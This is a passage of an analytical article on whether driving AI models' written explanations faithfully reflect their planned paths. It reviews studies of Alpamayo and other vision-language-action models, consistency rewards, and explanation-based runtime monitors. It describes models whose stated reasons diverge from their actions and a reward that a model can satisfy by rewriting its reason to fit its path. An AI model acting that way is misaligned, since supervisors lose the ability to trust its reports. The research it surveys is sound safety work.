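The track tests used a single planner with known faults. Tomov calls it an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, and according to the preprint, it was slightly weak at starting from a standstill. Explanations can reveal faults like these, and a more reliable car would have fewer of them.

Kenny and colleagues also present their three cases as situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. Such cases are a reasonable way to demonstrate a new method, but they are little evidence of how often the labels help, distract or mislead. With an average precision of 23%, the labels must have failed to match the scene many times, and how those mismatches affected the driver would be at least as interesting as the successes.

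The cases also don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the same screen showed the detected objects and the planned path. A path running through a cyclist is a warning even without a label. In the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues, displays of this kind appeared to improve takeovers without giving any reason for the car's decisions. To find out what the concept scores add, researchers would have to show some drivers only the map and path.

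Such an experiment could also measure whether drivers stop more of the car's dangerous plans with explanations, which the study did not measure. Suppose drivers catch 60% of dangerous plans without explanations and 78% with them, as in the earlier illustration. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 100 dangerous plans in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few drivers faced them all. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, they would need about 100,000 plans per condition in ordinary driving. On a closed course, a team could instead stage the dangerous plans, with dummy cyclists and the backup brakes switched on, and count needless takeovers in the same sessions.

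The results are limited evidence about ordinary owners, because the driver on the track was experienced, had two colleagues in the car and knew that the purpose was to test the software. The online experiments included nonexperts, but they had no car to control. The study contains no crashes or near misses to compare, so The Rundown treats the effect on crashes as unestablished. Kenny and colleagues' preprint makes a stronger claim, that better anticipation ultimately results in safer driving. The cyclist case makes that plausible for safety drivers of prototypes, but the evidence is one person's slower approach.

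### Passengers on real roads

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations for passengers in actual vehicles on real roads. They used mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real surroundings, to compare displays of what the car perceives, displays of what it attends to, and a combination of the two. Some explanations stayed on throughout the drive, and others appeared only in risky situations.

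Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and their own situation awareness, without adding to their mental workload. These ratings improved even when the display didn't give the underlying cause of the car's actions. In Avetisyan and colleagues' online study, explanations that did more than name an object likewise had no clear benefit. Passengers may mostly want to know that the car has noticed an object, such as a lorry.

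The finding is hard to use for safety because the improvements were in how safe and aware passengers felt. Kenny and colleagues also class the experiment as one in which a human driver stood in for the automation. A display in such a car can show objects that software has detected, but it can't faithfully report why the car braked, because a person made that decision. The drive therefore could not show whether passengers would notice a planner's mistake, and a competent human driver would make few mistakes for them to notice.

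Kim and colleagues found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to choose when an explanation appears, which would help most when passengers already have too much information. The same filter might help a supervising driver, since fewer messages mean fewer glances at the screen. But if the software misses a hazard such as a motorcycle, it will rate the situation as safe and display nothing.

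In a later study, *TimelyTale*, the same research group (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) again used a hidden human driver, known as the Wizard of Oz method. The passengers were unfamiliar with highly automated vehicles and could do other things during the ride. The team asked them when they wanted an explanation and what it should contain, and recorded sensor data on the surroundings, the driving and the passengers.

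Using a hidden driver makes the experiment legal and reasonably safe, but different drivers have to drive alike, each has to drive consistently across sessions, and the passengers have to believe that the car is automated. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison by Pai and colleagues that found no significant difference in people's perceptions or behavior between a car with real automation and one with a hidden driver. That supports using the method to study passengers' reactions, but the method doesn't help answer questions about faulty software, because the hidden driver replaces the software.

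Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict when passengers would want an explanation, and found that the most useful data were the vehicle's motion and the passengers' physiological signals. A car using such a model might stay silent on a smooth stretch and give an explanation when a sudden movement unsettled a passenger. This would suit someone who is reading and would otherwise have to keep looking up to check the road.

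A model trained on passengers' requests for explanations would not meet the needs of a supervising driver. People often want an explanation only in reaction to a movement that has already happened, and they may not want one at all. If a car pulls out smoothly in front of a motorcycle, for example, its passenger may have no reason to ask. Kim and colleagues recognise that over-trust is a danger even at Level 4, where a passenger may assume that the car can cope with weather or roads outside its design limits. The model would not learn to warn passengers about those limits unless they already suspected a problem.

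## Tests of whether the stated reason steers the car

Researchers can test a driving model's explanations for faithfulness without a passenger or a road. They edit the reason the model has written, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the planned path changes. If the written reason produced a car's plan to stop for a pedestrian, replacing that reason with "the road is clear" should make the car plan to drive on. Since late 2025, several teams have run such tests on vision-language-action models, most often on NVIDIA's Alpamayo, because anyone can download and run it.

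### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo's built-in prompt asks for the reasoning first and the future trajectory second. The reasoning is usually one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) calls this a chain of causation and describes three steps:

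1. A language model that also accepts images processes the camera views, the car's recent motion and any route instructions.
2. The same model writes the reason, one word or part of a word at a time.
3. A separate trajectory generator starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds, at intervals of a tenth of a second.

Each refinement in the third step has the form

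$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r)$$

where *a* is the list of accelerations and curvatures, *o* stands for the camera images and past motion, *r* is the written reason, and *v* is a learned function that gives the direction of the adjustment. Since *v* takes both *o* and *r*, training could produce a function that relies on the images and motion and ignores the reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same connection: the generator draws on stored values for the images, the motion and the prompt as well as for the reason.

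Alpamayo learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. Each label names a driving decision from a fixed list and the causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. People checked about a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest from the video and a record of what the car did next. As with BDD-X, the reasons are therefore an observer's account of recorded driving.

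### What NVIDIA reports

NVIDIA trained the model to imitate these examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a chosen measure. One reward was for agreement between the stated reason and the path. Rules translated the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The model received a reward of 1 if these actions matched the stated intention in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.

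| Training | Agreement of reason and path | Grade for the reason (0–5) | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safe paths | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's claim that reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37% refers to the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons (second row), the reasons became more plausible and another AI model graded them much higher, but they matched the car's path less often.

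The 37% figure comes from a version of the model with half a billion parameters, while the Alpamayo 1.5 that outsiders test has ten billion. The score also appears to use the same kind of matching between reason and path that the training rewarded. A model can earn that reward by changing its path to fit the reason or by changing its reason to fit the path, and only the first would make the reason a cause of the driving.

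NVIDIA also reports that the system takes 99 milliseconds to go from camera image to path on a high-end graphics processor, and that 70 of those milliseconds are spent writing a 40-token reason. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds, so writing the reason adds little delay on hardware this fast. Other set-ups are slower. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 takes 2.30 seconds to plan six candidate paths, during which a car at the same speed would travel 32 metres.

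Training on reasons seems to improve the driving. In difficult scenes, the average path error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases, down from 17%. Close encounters fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

Better driving doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, even if it isn't faithful. For example, training a model to name the important objects in a scene could improve how it processes images, and the trained model could then plan from the images without using its explanation.

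### Training without the reason

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how much reasons contribute by training versions of the same model with different information. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasons and fine-tuned a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters. They scored each version's plans for the next three seconds in two ways, each out of 100. The open-loop score compares a plan with a human driver's recorded path. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the plan while the other traffic replays its recorded movements.

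| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with a written reason | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same inputs, no reason | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only, no images or reason | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and a written reason, no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out either the reason or the cameras made no difference to the scores. The model mostly continued the car's recent motion in the direction of the route, which is usually close to what a human driver does over the next three seconds. Reinforcement learning did not change this, though Song and colleagues rewarded accurate paths and a correct answer format, not agreement between the reason and the path.

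The third row also points to a weakness in the test. A model without cameras can't detect a child in the road, so its score of 92.9 means the benchmark must contain few moments when the road ahead matters. Such a benchmark could show no benefit from a reason that is essential in emergencies.

Song and colleagues also edited reasons in a trained model. When they replaced the stated driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion, so that a past drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned path changed sides while the written reason still supported the original direction.

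A passenger would be safer in a car that ignored the swapped decision, since the decision was wrong. But the display in such a car would give the passenger little help in predicting what the car was going to do, even when the reason shown was correct.

### Editing the reasons of four models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons given by four existing models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its path as a continuation of its text, while ORION condenses its reasoning into a single internal signal for its planner. The edits included deleting the reason, replacing it with meaningless filler, and rewriting it to state a different decision, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left".

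A path can change a little whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues corrected for this by also paraphrasing each reason and subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit *T* in a scene *s*, the corrected effect is

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

where *a*_self is the path that follows the model's own reason, *a*_T is the path after the edit, *a*_para is the path after the paraphrase, and *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a false decision moved the path by 1 metre and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4 metres, the corrected effect would be 0.6 metres.

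For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision to give a false reason had an average corrected effect of 0.639 metres. That is about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 3.28 metres. The table gives this percentage for each model. The figures come from real-world driving events for every model except ORION, which Manalu and colleagues tested on a different dataset.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten |
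|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its content. Removing the reason changed AutoVLA's path the most, and an opposite instruction affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to two other kinds of contradictory text (2% and 3%). Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19% for all three kinds of contradictory text.

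In the first row of the table, a false reason pushed Alpamayo-1.5 off its path, but deleting the reason had almost the same effect as paraphrasing it. The generator could apparently produce the usual path from the images and past motion alone, so the correct reason added little. A false reason can therefore change what the car does even if the correct reason isn't what normally produces the decision.

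An effect of 19% is also not negligible on the road. The false decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. The 19% is measured against the effect of blanking the cameras, which is so drastic that even a small share of it can matter to a cyclist beside the car.

Manalu and colleagues then edited the images to remove the object that the model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model write a new reason and path. The new reasons no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The path did not always change with the reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

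### Left, right and the shape of the road

Without editing anything, Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's reason stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Both Alpamayo results are close to the 50% expected by chance.

The figures for Alpamayo may say more about roads than about reasons. Manalu and colleagues used the sideways position of the path's last point and describe no correction for bends. At 50 km/h, a car travels 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, simply following the lane puts it about

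$$\frac{89^2}{2 \times 500} \approx 7.9 \text{ metres}$$

to the left of where it was pointing. A car that nudged half a metre to the right around a parked van would still end more than 7 metres to the left, and the test would count its reason as false. Even a complete lane change, of perhaps 3.5 metres, would not reverse the result.

The last point of the path may also fail to show a nudge. NVIDIA defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, so a car may move right, pass the obstacle and return to the centre before the path ends.

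The measure can detect agreement, since AutoVLA scored 187 of 202 on one dataset and followed its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the dataset used for Alpamayo. But AutoVLA's stated moves may have been mostly turns at junctions, which change the path much more than a gentle bend does. On the first dataset, its left and right paths ended a median of 7.06 metres apart. The median gap for Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.01 metres, which would be surprising if many of its stated moves were turns and its path followed them.

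Human judgements of each path in its surroundings give a better estimate. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They annotated 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, and first set aside 50 whose reasons were wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. The path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100.

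This result is much better than a coin toss, but it doesn't correct the figure of 71 out of 155, because Yu and colleagues included many easy cases such as keeping to the lane, chose their scenes for variety, and used simulations built from real drives. Their result suggests that Alpamayo's reasons fail to describe its path about a quarter of the time, even when the reasons are sound. The true rate for sideways moves alone remains uncertain.

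### The stopped vehicle turned sideways

Cercola and colleagues studied a more dangerous mismatch, in which the model detects an obstacle but still drives into it. In simulated scenes with a stationary object in the lane, 58.1% of Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths ran into the space the object occupied. A simple statistical classifier using the model's internal values could tell almost without error whether the object was there, so the information had reached the model.

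In one test, researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the car from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of stated reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the car's planned travel distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres.

A driver reading the display would have seen the car's stated intention change completely while its plan hardly changed. But the test is weaker evidence than it appears that the text has no influence, because turning the vehicle also changes the image, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge. A vehicle standing across the lane takes up less of the lane's length, so the car may have had slightly more room. Most plans at this distance also already had the car braking almost to a stop, though too late, so text calling for a stop could have changed little.

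Their other results don't share these problems. In 120 real driving clips, swapping reasons between scenes changed forward travel less than altering any other input they tested. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed it by far the most, roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Across 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance rose with the car's speed (a correlation of 0.65) but was unrelated to the distance to the object (0.01). This was not dangerous in these scenes because no braking was necessary.

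Alpamayo-1.5 drove a simulated car through 24 scenes in which a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal driving, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

This combination is the worst one for a supervising driver because checking the explanation against the road would reveal no fault. "Stop for the vehicle ahead" correctly describes the road and states the right action. The experiments with deliberately wrong explanations did not include this kind of false reassurance, in which the explanation is right but the car does not brake as it says.

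### Understanding a scene and driving through it

In some benchmarks, driving models answer questions, and good answers count as evidence of good reasoning. DriveBench (2025), for instance, has questions about important objects, motion, traffic signs and road markings. Correct answers would show that a model can interpret a scene, but not that its answers affect its driving.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities, using 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to error in predicting the car's actual path (a correlation of −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

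Alpamayo-1.5 had one of the smaller path errors but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Answer format may explain part of the low score, because Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software could not interpret it. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path did not change. One scene is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

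### Why the studies disagree

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, reached a much more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers ran the model on empty simulated roads and replaced its reasons with text about an obstacle that wasn't there. When the text repeatedly described another car, the model's car travelled 20.1 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. On a second route, the model repeatedly got stuck after inventing obstacles such as speed bumps and animals, and it didn't finish any of its four trials. It finished every time when the researchers supplied text telling it to accelerate.

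| Test of edited text | Model | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Their own | Real driving data | Score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 |
| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | Real driving data | Path moved 0.64 m on average |
| Cercola and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | Real driving clips | Smaller than any other input's effect on forward travel |
| Chembu and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | One real scene | None |
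| Nguyen and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | Empty simulated road | 20.1 m less travel after 5.9 s |

The studies disagree less than they first appear to. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, false text about a car shortened the predicted travel in a single plan by only 0.39 metres over two seconds, no larger than the effects that Manalu and colleagues call weak. The 20 metres built up because the model received false text at every step. Each slightly slower plan also lowered the car's recent speed, which may have slowed the next plan further, since Cercola and colleagues found that recent speed largely determines the next plan.

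Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in the CARLA simulator, whose images look different from the real camera images the model learned from. They expect this difference to have weakened the model's use of vision, so they describe the effects they measured as upper limits. An empty road also has no obstacle that could contradict the text. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's influence depends on how visually prominent an obstacle is, which fits the weaker effects on real images.

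The studies also measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's stated intentions matched its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, far more reliably than Alpamayo's did near a hazard. But a shuffled version of ORION's text had the same effect on its path as the original, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had almost twice the effect. So although ORION's reasons agreed with its driving, their meaning did not influence it. ORION would therefore rank above Alpamayo-1.5 in a test that only compares reasons with paths, but below it in a test that edits the reasons.

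#### Which versions had reinforcement learning

The papers appear to contradict each other about how Alpamayo-R1 was trained. *Alpamayo-R1* presents reinforcement learning as a central part of the method, and Yu and colleagues describe the model the same way. Manalu and colleagues, who ran the published weights, state that Alpamayo-R1 was trained only to imitate labelled examples (supervised training) and that reinforcement learning came with Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues also treat 1.5, not R1, as the model trained with reinforcement learning.

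Most likely, the paper describes a method that NVIDIA had tested internally, while the version of R1 that it released had not gone through the last stage. If so, the 37% improvement is not evidence about the R1 that outsiders tested, and poor results for R1 don't show that consistency rewards fail.

Nguyen and colleagues found that edited text had three to five times more effect on 1.5 than on R1, and they credit reinforcement learning for the difference. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, either of which could have made its path more sensitive to text.

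Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. A person judged the stated reasons for 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often made the car's paths more accurate even where the reason had not changed or had become worse. So it can improve the driving without first improving the stated reason.

### Rewarding agreement

A consistency reward is the easiest remedy to add, and other developers have used versions of it since NVIDIA did. It should make displays less misleading, because a car whose reasons match its movements is easier to predict. But Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between reasons and movements is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could choose its path based on the car's speed and then write a reason to match.

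They propose checking more of the chain. Their system, Pinocchio, is a separate model that judges five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification

A driving model trained with these judgements as its reward scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained with the existing kind of consistency reward, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce path error. In artificially edited scenes with rare events, it responded 1.6 times as much to the changes as a leading existing model. The 4% gain is small, and Foutter and colleagues state that even a perfect score would not prove that the reason produced the path.

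Rewarding a model when its explanation matches its driving may also weaken its reasoning about causes. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they were built on, or with close relatives of those models. Alpamayo-1.5 lost the most on questions about causes, 33.7 percentage points, while a model whose rewards graded its answers separately from its driving lost 2.3. The researchers suspect that rewards tying the text to familiar paths teach a model to describe usual driving instead of working out causes. Four pairs are too few to establish this, but developers could test the same model before and after adding the reward.

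### Guiding the path as the model generates it

Cercola and colleagues left Alpamayo-1.5's training alone and intervened while it was generating a path. At each refinement step, they added a term that pushes the path towards stopping in time:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r) - \eta\, \nabla E(a_t)$$

*E* is a penalty that grows when the path goes past a safe stopping point, ∇*E* is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and *η* sets the strength of the push. The calculation took 3.8 milliseconds.

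When Alpamayo-1.5 was given the obstacle's exact position, the share of its paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was 8 metres away, too close for the car to stop. In the 24 simulated drives that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model could therefore produce a safe plan, but its normal inputs did not lead it to do so.

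Choosing the best of several paths would have been less effective, because in about a fifth of Cercola and colleagues' real scenes, all six of Alpamayo's candidate paths ran into the object. Yu and colleagues describe a similar method by Wu and colleagues, in which a robot arm generated several possible movements and carried out one whose predicted result matched its written plan.

A car on the road would not be given the obstacle's exact position. Cercola and colleagues trained small additional networks to estimate it from the model's internal values, which reduced the share of bad paths on new simulated sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. The networks did not transfer to a simulator with more realistic images. After retraining, they could detect vehicles there but had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, which could cause needless braking.

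The researchers also tried using the written reason to decide when to brake. Adding it to their best visual detector raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points. Guidance of this kind can make a car that states "stop" more likely to stop, but the improvement comes from the visual information, so the stated reason is still only a description, though it is right more often.

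### Making the path depend on the reason

The most direct remedy is to give the trajectory generator only the reason. Foutter and colleagues write this condition as a chain in which the images produce a description, the description produces a justification, the justification produces a decision, and the decision alone produces the path. If someone changed the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, because the generator would have no images from which to recover the original plan. CW-Net meets a similar condition with its concept scores, but it only has to choose among paths that another network has proposed.

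A sentence such as "Nudge left to pass the cyclist" omits the distance, the speed and the curve of the road, so a generator that received only those words could not steer safely. Tang and colleagues note that language describes geometry and motion only indirectly. Developers could add exact numbers, but the longer text would take more time to write and be harder for a driver to read.

A less strict design could use the text to choose whether to stop, go or change lanes, and the images to set the exact path within that decision. A display could then show the decision, which the car must follow. Researchers could test such a car by editing its decision, as Manalu and colleagues did, and would expect the path to change every time.

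A car that had to follow its stated reasons would also follow the bad ones. Of the 150 reasons that Yu and colleagues checked, 43 were wrong about the scene or lacked clear support in the images, and seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, such as overtaking into the path of an oncoming car. They chose varied scenes, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. A car bound by its reasons would have planned each of those seven manoeuvres unless another system stopped it. At present, the images and recent motion can sometimes override a bad reason, which makes the explanation less faithful but may prevent a crash.

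## Changes in the explanation as an automatic warning signal

A runtime monitor, software that raises an alarm when something looks wrong with the driving system during operation, can check explanations without taking anyone's eyes off the road. After each plan, it could compare the new reasoning trace with a reference, such as an earlier trace or the planned path. If the two differed too much, the car could slow down, switch to a backup system or alert a person. *Alpamayo-R1* lists such cross-checks among the advantages of reasoning in text. The trace doesn't have to be easy to read here, or even faithful, as long as it changes when the driving goes wrong.

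### Noise, darkness and fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the idea on Alpamayo-R1 with 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They degraded the images from all the cameras in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and dense fog. They compared the explanation and path from each degraded version with those from the clean images, and counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed.

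The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, or 34%. The path deviated from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. In a typical failure, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention."

These distances are much smaller on the road than they sound. The measure treats the whole path as one long list of coordinates:

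$$\lVert \hat{T}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{T}_{\text{degraded}} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^2}$$

Here *d* is the distance between matching waypoints, and each path has 64 waypoints. If every waypoint moved by 1 metre, the measure would be √64 = 8 metres. Dividing by 8 gives a typical shift per waypoint of 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The paper's accuracy figures support this reading. The clean and degraded paths were on average 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the path the car took, so on average they were at most about 4.1 metres apart. The average deviation over all comparisons was 10.2 metres, which is possible only if the measure adds up over the waypoints.

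This affects the definition of danger but not the ratio of 5.3 between the two groups. Priyadershi and Frtunikj class a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. Spread over the path, that is about 0.6 metres per waypoint, or 1.1 metres at the end if the gap grows steadily. The shift can also be along the road, in which case the car only arrives slightly earlier or later.

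A path can also deviate widely without being worse. Darkening the images moved 52% of paths past the 5-metre limit but increased the average error by only 0.05 metres, which could be due to chance. Some paths presumably got worse while others improved. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the explanation may reveal a problem before the path gets visibly worse, but many of these changes may also have been harmless.

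Randomness may have inflated the gap between the two groups. Alpamayo generates its words partly at random, and it also uses random numbers as the starting point for its path. The researchers reset the random sequence to the same point before each run. If the words and the path draw on one sequence, an explanation a few words longer would give the path different starting numbers, which alone could shift it. The researchers do not describe a check for this. Running the clean images twice with different random numbers would show how much the path moves without any degradation.

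### Why 0.99 becomes 0.53

In the paper, the correlation between changed explanations and path deviation is 0.99 across the eight kinds of degradation and 0.53 across single comparisons.

The higher figure compares averages. Under the mildest noise, 18% of explanations changed and 19% of paths moved past the limit, and under the heaviest, these shares rose to 53% and 71%. Stronger degradation increases both, so the eight averages fall almost on a line. They would do so even if the explanations changed in different scenes from those where the paths shifted.

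A warning system in a car has to work on individual scenes, so only the 0.53 correlation describes its performance. Squared, it means that changes in the explanation account for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved. The correlation also falls as the images get worse, from 0.64 in the mildest noise to 0.38 in the heaviest. In the mildest noise, 15 scenes in 100 had both a changed explanation and a large deviation, compared with about three expected by chance. In the heaviest, 45 in 100 had both, compared with about 37 expected by chance.

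### False and missed alarms

The published detection rates can be converted into alarms per 100 scenes, with rounding:

| Degradation | Large deviations | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 19 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Light fog | 18 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Brightening | 35 | 25 | 9 | 7 |
| Darkening | 52 | 33 | 19 | 6 |
| Dense fog | 47 | 28 | 19 | 5 |
| Heaviest noise | 71 | 45 | 26 | 8 |
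| All eight kinds | 44 | 28 | 15 | 6 |

Overall, the alarm caught 65% of large deviations and went off in 10% of the other scenes. 83% of its alarms were correct, but that share depends on how common large deviations are. If only one path in 100 had a large deviation and the detection rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 17 would be correct. With the better rates from the mildest noise, about one in six would be correct.

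The misses are more worrying in dense fog, where the alarm failed to detect two in five large deviations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that when the images are too poor, the language part of the model defaults to phrases common in its training. The text then stays fluent and stable even though the path is wrong. Under the heaviest noise, the path deviated by an average of 8.6 metres, or about 1.1 metres per waypoint, even when the text was unchanged.

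The model stated that the lane ahead was clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted, so the wording gave no warning. *Don't Blink* (2026) describes a similar failure in general models that reason about images. They use the image at first, but expectations from text then override it and lead to a confident wrong answer. A monitor that reads only the text cannot detect this failure, and a person reading one explanation would do no better.

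The alarm also performs unevenly across manoeuvres. Explanations changed most often during overtaking (58%), although the average path error there rose by only 0.14 metres in heavy noise. The error rose by more than twice as much when the car was following another vehicle or responding to a stop signal. A car using this alarm might therefore interrupt many sound overtaking plans.

### Symptom and cause

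A changed explanation can warn of a bad path without causing it. If fog hides the car in front, the language model may stop mentioning the car and the trajectory generator may stop braking for it, both because of the same poor image. Correcting the explanation would not then restore the braking. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that their result is a correlation and that the text and path may share a source without either controlling the other.

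Tests in which researchers edited the same model's text suggest that this is mostly what happens. When Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo-R1 that a stationary car was blocking its lane, the distance it planned to travel over two seconds fell by only 0.07 metres. Manalu and colleagues' strongest edit moved its path by 0.48 metres more than a paraphrase did. In *Lost in Fog*, the gap between changed and unchanged explanations was 2.2 metres per waypoint, too large for the words alone to explain.

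An alarm based on changes in the explanation works only while those changes and the driving faults have the same source. It will miss faults that arise in the trajectory generator alone, such as the cases in which Alpamayo-1.5 detected a stopped vehicle and still drove into it. Developers could also ruin the alarm by accident if they trained the model to word its explanations more consistently. The explanations would then change less in fog, but the paths might be no safer.

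When a model's text influences the path it plans, a false reason can cause the car to fail. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly fed Alpamayo-1.5 the statement that the road was clear while a real obstacle stood ahead. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. To catch this kind of error, a monitor would have to compare the text with the images before the model plans a path. Comparing the text with the path would not reveal the error, because the car's path matched the false text.

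### The 11.8% gain in accuracy

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that writing a reason makes the path 11.8% more accurate. Averaged over clean and degraded images, the path error was 2.06 metres with a reason and 2.33 metres without one. Lane changes improved most, by 0.91 metres. If writing a reason does improve accuracy, removing the text to save time would reduce safety.

The researchers removed the reason by cutting Alpamayo-R1's text from a maximum of 512 tokens to a single token. The model had learned to plan after a full sentence, so it was not trained for this situation. Its driving might have suffered because the usual text was missing, regardless of what that text said. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with meaningless text of equal length.

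Manalu and colleagues ran nearly that comparison. Deleting Alpamayo-R1's reason moved its path by 0.219 metres more than a paraphrase did, while replacing it with filler of the same length moved it by only 0.027 metres. Most of the effect of deletion therefore came from the absence of text rather than the loss of its meaning. This makes the 11.8% look too high as an estimate of what the reasoning contributes, but it doesn't settle the question, because they measured how far the path moved and not whether it became less accurate.

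Cutting off a model's text mid-sentence is a poor way to measure how much writing reasons helps it plan. A fairer test trains one model to write reasons and another to plan without them, as NVIDIA and Song and colleagues did. Song and colleagues found no benefit. NVIDIA found a gain of only 2% to 7% in ordinary scenes but a larger one in difficult scenes, so reasons may well help there.

### When there is no clean image

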